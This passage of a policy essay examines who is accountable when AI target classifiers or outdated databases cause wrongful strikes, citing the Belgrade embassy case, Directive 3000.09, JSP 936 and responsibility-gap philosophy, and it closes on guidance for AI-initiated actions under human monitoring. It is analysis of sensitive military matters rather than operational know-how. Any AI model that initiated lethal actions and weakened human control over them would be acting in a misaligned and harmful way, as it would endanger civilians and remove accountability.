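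An older case involving outdated data shows that a state can pay compensation for a wrong identification without its aircrew or senior leaders being held criminally responsible. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the building had been misidentified as a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but the databases that should have revealed the error still had its old address. The committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. The United States apologised and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later $28 million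 for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

A state does not automatically break Article 57 by hitting the wrong target, because its duty is to make every feasible effort to verify the target, and that effort can fail. But a state has less excuse for ignorance than any one of its officers. At Minab, the person who approved the target may never have seen the analyst's note from 2019, but the note was in an American government system. It would be odd to say that a government had met its duty to verify when its planners could not find a correction it already held.

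### Rules for weapons and for advice

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, identify and prioritise candidates.

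A classifier built into a missile system could therefore come under the directive even if its label were only a suggestion to the crew. The coastal classifier would not, because it isn't connected to a weapon. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive leaves out systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets because it wrongly presumes that they preserve human judgement. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems and to make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

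The latest public version of the directive dates from January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. No new text had been published by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon trying to put AI into weapons while nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress may settle part of this. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate bill would spell out "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, which would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. An investigator could use these records to establish whether a person or a program had introduced a wrong identification.

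The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers object recognition software for intelligence and surveillance, as well as decision-support tools. Its stated basis is meaningful human control, "and therefore human responsibility and accountability", which people exercise through involvement suited to the context. Anything AI helped to produce must be marked as such. Where AI gives "advice" to an operator, staff should identify other sources of information and where they came from, so that they can tell how much influence the AI has.

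In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. The British equivalent of the coastal post would therefore have to tell the commander that a classifier had been used, but would not be required to look for other sources. In each main branch of the ministry, a nominated person is responsible for ensuring that everyone who works with AI is suitably qualified and experienced, which would include the analyst at the screen. Senior leaders must ensure that the managers they delegate authority to are competent and have adequate resources. The ministry describes the document as in many ways an "ideal end state" that its organisations cannot yet fully meet.

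The current version dates from November 2024 and is due for review at least every two years. The policy behind it may be changing. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons concern systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They therefore do not cover a program that identifies a target but leaves the decision to an officer, even if the officer approves everything it proposes. In November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it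 should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover an advisory label? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | In force for parties; widely regarded as binding on others | Yes, if someone uses the label to plan or decide an attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text; no public update | Only as part of a weapon system |
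| JSP 936 | November 2024 version; review due | Yes |
| UN talks | Two years to develop an instrument | No |

### Arguments about a responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that there would always be someone to hold responsible, even under better rules. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A programmer who writes every entry in a radar library can foresee what a lookup will return. But nobody writes the rules in a neural network, and a machine that keeps learning in use may do things neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

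Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered, its programmers can point out that they disclosed the risk of mistakes, and its commander can object that the machine chose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he thought it wrong to use these weapons at all.

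Both arguments are weaker against the coastal classifier, which does not learn in use or choose what to attack. Its developers can't predict each label, but they can measure how often it is wrong. A commander who relies on a tool with a known error rate accepts that risk, as an artillery officer accepts that shells scatter. Matthias could point out that nobody has measured the error rate for a new receiver or an unfamiliar emitter, but somebody decided to use the classifier without that measurement, and that decision was foreseeable and under human control. Only an error that reasonable testing would have missed leaves nobody to blame, as with a hidden crack in an aircraft's wing.

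In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take undeserved blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The crumple zone of a car similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although automation had limited what the operators understood and could do.

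The four shoot-downs support Elish only in part. Nobody on the *Vincennes* or in the Patriot crew received lasting punishment, while the captain of the *Gettysburg* took most of the blame for failures that the Navy also traced to his superiors. Militaries may protect their operators more readily than airlines do, especially when a foreign government is the accuser. Operators can also be negligent. If working with a machine always excused analysts, they would have one less reason to check its labels. Her idea is best used before assigning blame, to ask what the operator could have noticed and done in the time available.

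In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions meant to prevent both problems. The first, tracking, requires the system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

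These conditions require more than having a person press the final button. When the coastal classifier gives a weather radar one of its three labels, it fails to track an important fact, because its output doesn't show that the emitter is unfamiliar. Tracing fails if the developer understands this limitation but expects the analyst to take responsibility, and the analyst does so without knowing about it. Telling the analyst would fix the tracing failure, and adding an "unknown" category would partly fix the tracking failure.

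It is much less clear how well a system must meet these conditions. Every sensor misses some relevant facts, and a large organisation may have no single person who understands the receiver, the classifier and the database. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, but they could do so without agreeing on how long an officer must look at a target. Some arrangements still clearly fail the conditions, such as a review in which nobody can see where the label came from.

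Other critics see no responsibility gap. Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, argued that armed forces already divide responsibility among those who act, those who command them and those who set the conditions under which they act. On this view, whoever orders a machine's use must still answer for it. Military organisations also record who could command whom at any moment, which most other organisations do not.

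This is right about authority inside a unit, but much of what determines a label happens outside the unit. The commander of a coastal post can't order a software company to add a category or another agency to correct its records. In the Belgrade case, the committee cited the split between agencies as its reason for not holding senior leaders criminally responsible. Investigators can therefore use the chain of command to identify who approved an attack, but they can't identify who should have prevented the mistake unless somebody assigned those duties beforehand.

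### Dividing the duties

A fair division of responsibility gives each party duties that match what it can find out and change. Otherwise, holding people responsible punishes them without preventing errors.

| Party | Can know | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the training data contained; whether the program can answer "unknown" | The categories; what the analyst sees beside the label |
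| Tester | How often the label is wrong, and with which receivers and emitters | The test conditions; the limits stated in the test report |
| Data owner | When somebody last confirmed an entry, and how | The entry; its date; who receives corrections |
| Analyst | The measurements and other evidence on the night | The assessment; requests for more evidence |
| Commander | The mission, the time available and the harm a mistake would do | Whether to attack, wait or look again |
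| Institution | Complaints and mistakes from every post | Purchases, staffing, the pace of work, links between databases |

Suppose in the wartime strait a system matches a signal's fingerprint to a radar previously recorded on an enemy missile boat. The match is correct, but the enemy navy sold the radar to a fishing company four years ago. A naval attaché reported the sale in a database the post cannot search. The commander orders a missile attack, which kills the crew of a trawler.

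The data owner has the most to explain, for leaving the entry unreviewed and letting a correction go unread. The institution must explain why the two databases were not connected. The tester has little to answer for, since a test of fingerprint matching would have found the system accurate. The developer's responsibility depends on whether the screen showed the entry's date. If 3% of such entries go out of date each year, a four-year-old entry has about an 11% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.97⁴), so an analyst who could see the date should have warned the commander and asked for a picture of the vessel. If the screen showed only the boat's name, the analyst had no particular reason to doubt it, though it was still worth mentioning that a radar can be moved. If there was time to look at the vessel before the attack, the commander, who had the duty under Article 57, must explain why nobody did.

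Now suppose the data are up to date, but the signal comes from a weather radar on a merchant ship and the classifier labels it "fire-control radar". The data owner has done nothing wrong, because no entry is false. The developer must explain why a program meant for an open strait had only three categories and no "unknown" output. The tester must explain why the test included only those three kinds of radar, when weather radars are easy to find. If the tester reported this limit, responsibility shifts to whoever in the institution accepted the classifier for use without passing on the warning. The analyst could have caught the error by comparing the signal's pulse measurements with those of other radars, but only if the post displayed these measurements.

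If the emitter were a secret new radar, nobody could have recorded it for training or testing. The developer would have an excuse for the system's failure to recognise it, but not for building a system that could never label an emitter as unknown.

The analyst and commander do the same things in both cases, so an inquiry that examined only their actions would recommend the same remedy for both mistakes, probably more training, even though one required a review of old entries and the other a different classifier.

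Dividing duties is risky because each party can blame the next or assume, as seems to have happened at Minab, that another is doing the checking. But the data owner and the commander can both be fully answerable for a death, each for a different failure. It would also help to name a person who answers for how the duties are divided and has the power to withdraw a system when nobody is responsible for one of them. The Responsible AI Senior Officers that JSP 936 requires in British defence organisations could do this. The accountable person whom Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose for each engagement would be well placed to explain the attack, but without that power could easily become the crumple zone that Elish described.

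The institution also has to find out that a mistake occurred. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, a military can assign every duty in the table and never learn that one was neglected.

### Volume, speed and the cost of delay

Several writers argue that fast, high-volume targeting turns human review into a formality. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think advisory systems structure a decision before the human gets involved. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the officer can still see the other possible targets. In the triage trap, the machine has already removed them, and the officer can only approve or refuse what is left. Teaching the officer to be sceptical would not restore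 the missing options.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports evidence from research on assistance in general. People who received direct answers, instead of help thinking a problem through, relied on the system more and were then worse at noticing even obvious errors. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found that on-screen labels did not significantly change decisions to shoot, and therefore judge some of the alarm premature. But their participants could see the target, and an officer who approves a name or a set of coordinates cannot, so Spatola's finding is probably the better guide to that work.

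Shereshevsky raises a problem that would remain even if every label were correct. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require armed forces to attack them all. A shortage of known targets has often limited their attacks. If software can supply 50 lawful targets a day where people once found 100 a year, that limit disappears, and the civilian harm that the law permits in each attack adds up. He and a colleague suggest presuming a strike unlawful if software helped to select the target and civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. The argument is theoretical, and he grants that an army intent on destruction might cause as much without the software.

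The case for speed is also about saving lives. The *Stark*'s crew did not fire, and 37 of them died. In a September 2026 memo on defences against drones, Defense Secretary Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo speeds up the approval of equipment and does not change the rules for firing it. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. If they can approve one without explaining why, busy officials will find it easier to approve.

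Whether a check is worth its delay depends on what the check can find. Let q be the chance that the label is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal the error, h the number of people a mistaken attack would kill, and w the number of deaths to expect from waiting. Counting only deaths, the check is worthwhile when

q × d × h > w

If a database lists a building as a barracks, 2% of such entries are wrong, a recent photograph would reveal half the errors, and a mistaken strike would kill 100 people, then checking a photograph first saves one life on average. The check is worth doing unless the delay would lose more than one life on average, which is unlikely for a building that is not about to move or fire. The result is different for an object flying at a ship. If there is a 10% chance that it is a friendly jet with a crew of two, and a second look would reveal that half the time, the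 check saves 0.1 lives on average. If waiting gives a real missile a 50% chance of killing 30 sailors, the delay loses 0.9 × 0.5 × 30, or 13.5, lives on average, so the ship's crew should fire.

The law does not reduce to this sum, and a commander can always imagine a large w. But the sum shows that the length of a review is a poor measure of its worth. If reviewers only reread the same database entry, d is close to zero, and they delay the attack without making it safer. Looking at a new photograph for 20 seconds could do more good than rereading the old entry for an hour.

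Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, makes a similar distinction. He would relax the checks for missile defence but keep them for deliberate strikes. For those strikes, he wants different people to find and authorise a target, and he wants the machine's confidence hidden until the analyst has recorded a judgement. The authorising officer would also give a one-sentence reason for the strike. Talbert says questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.

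When a government chooses the hour of an attack and the number of targets, it has largely created its own shortage of time, and it should not be able to argue that this shortage made verification infeasible. A defender of speed could answer that deliberate strikes are urgent too, because surprise lasts only a few hours and a launcher that survives the first day may kill people on the second. That is a good reason to act quickly once a war begins, but a poor one for leaving fixed targets unchecked beforehand, since planners had years to look at the site in Minab.

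American doctrine may soon make human review less frequent as well as shorter. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, cites targeting guidance from April 2026 that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The change would matter most when the human is tired, distracted or unsure, because an attack would go ahead unless someone stopped it, rather than waiting for someone to start it. If the officer on watch hesitated, they would have to answer for an attack that nobody had ordered.
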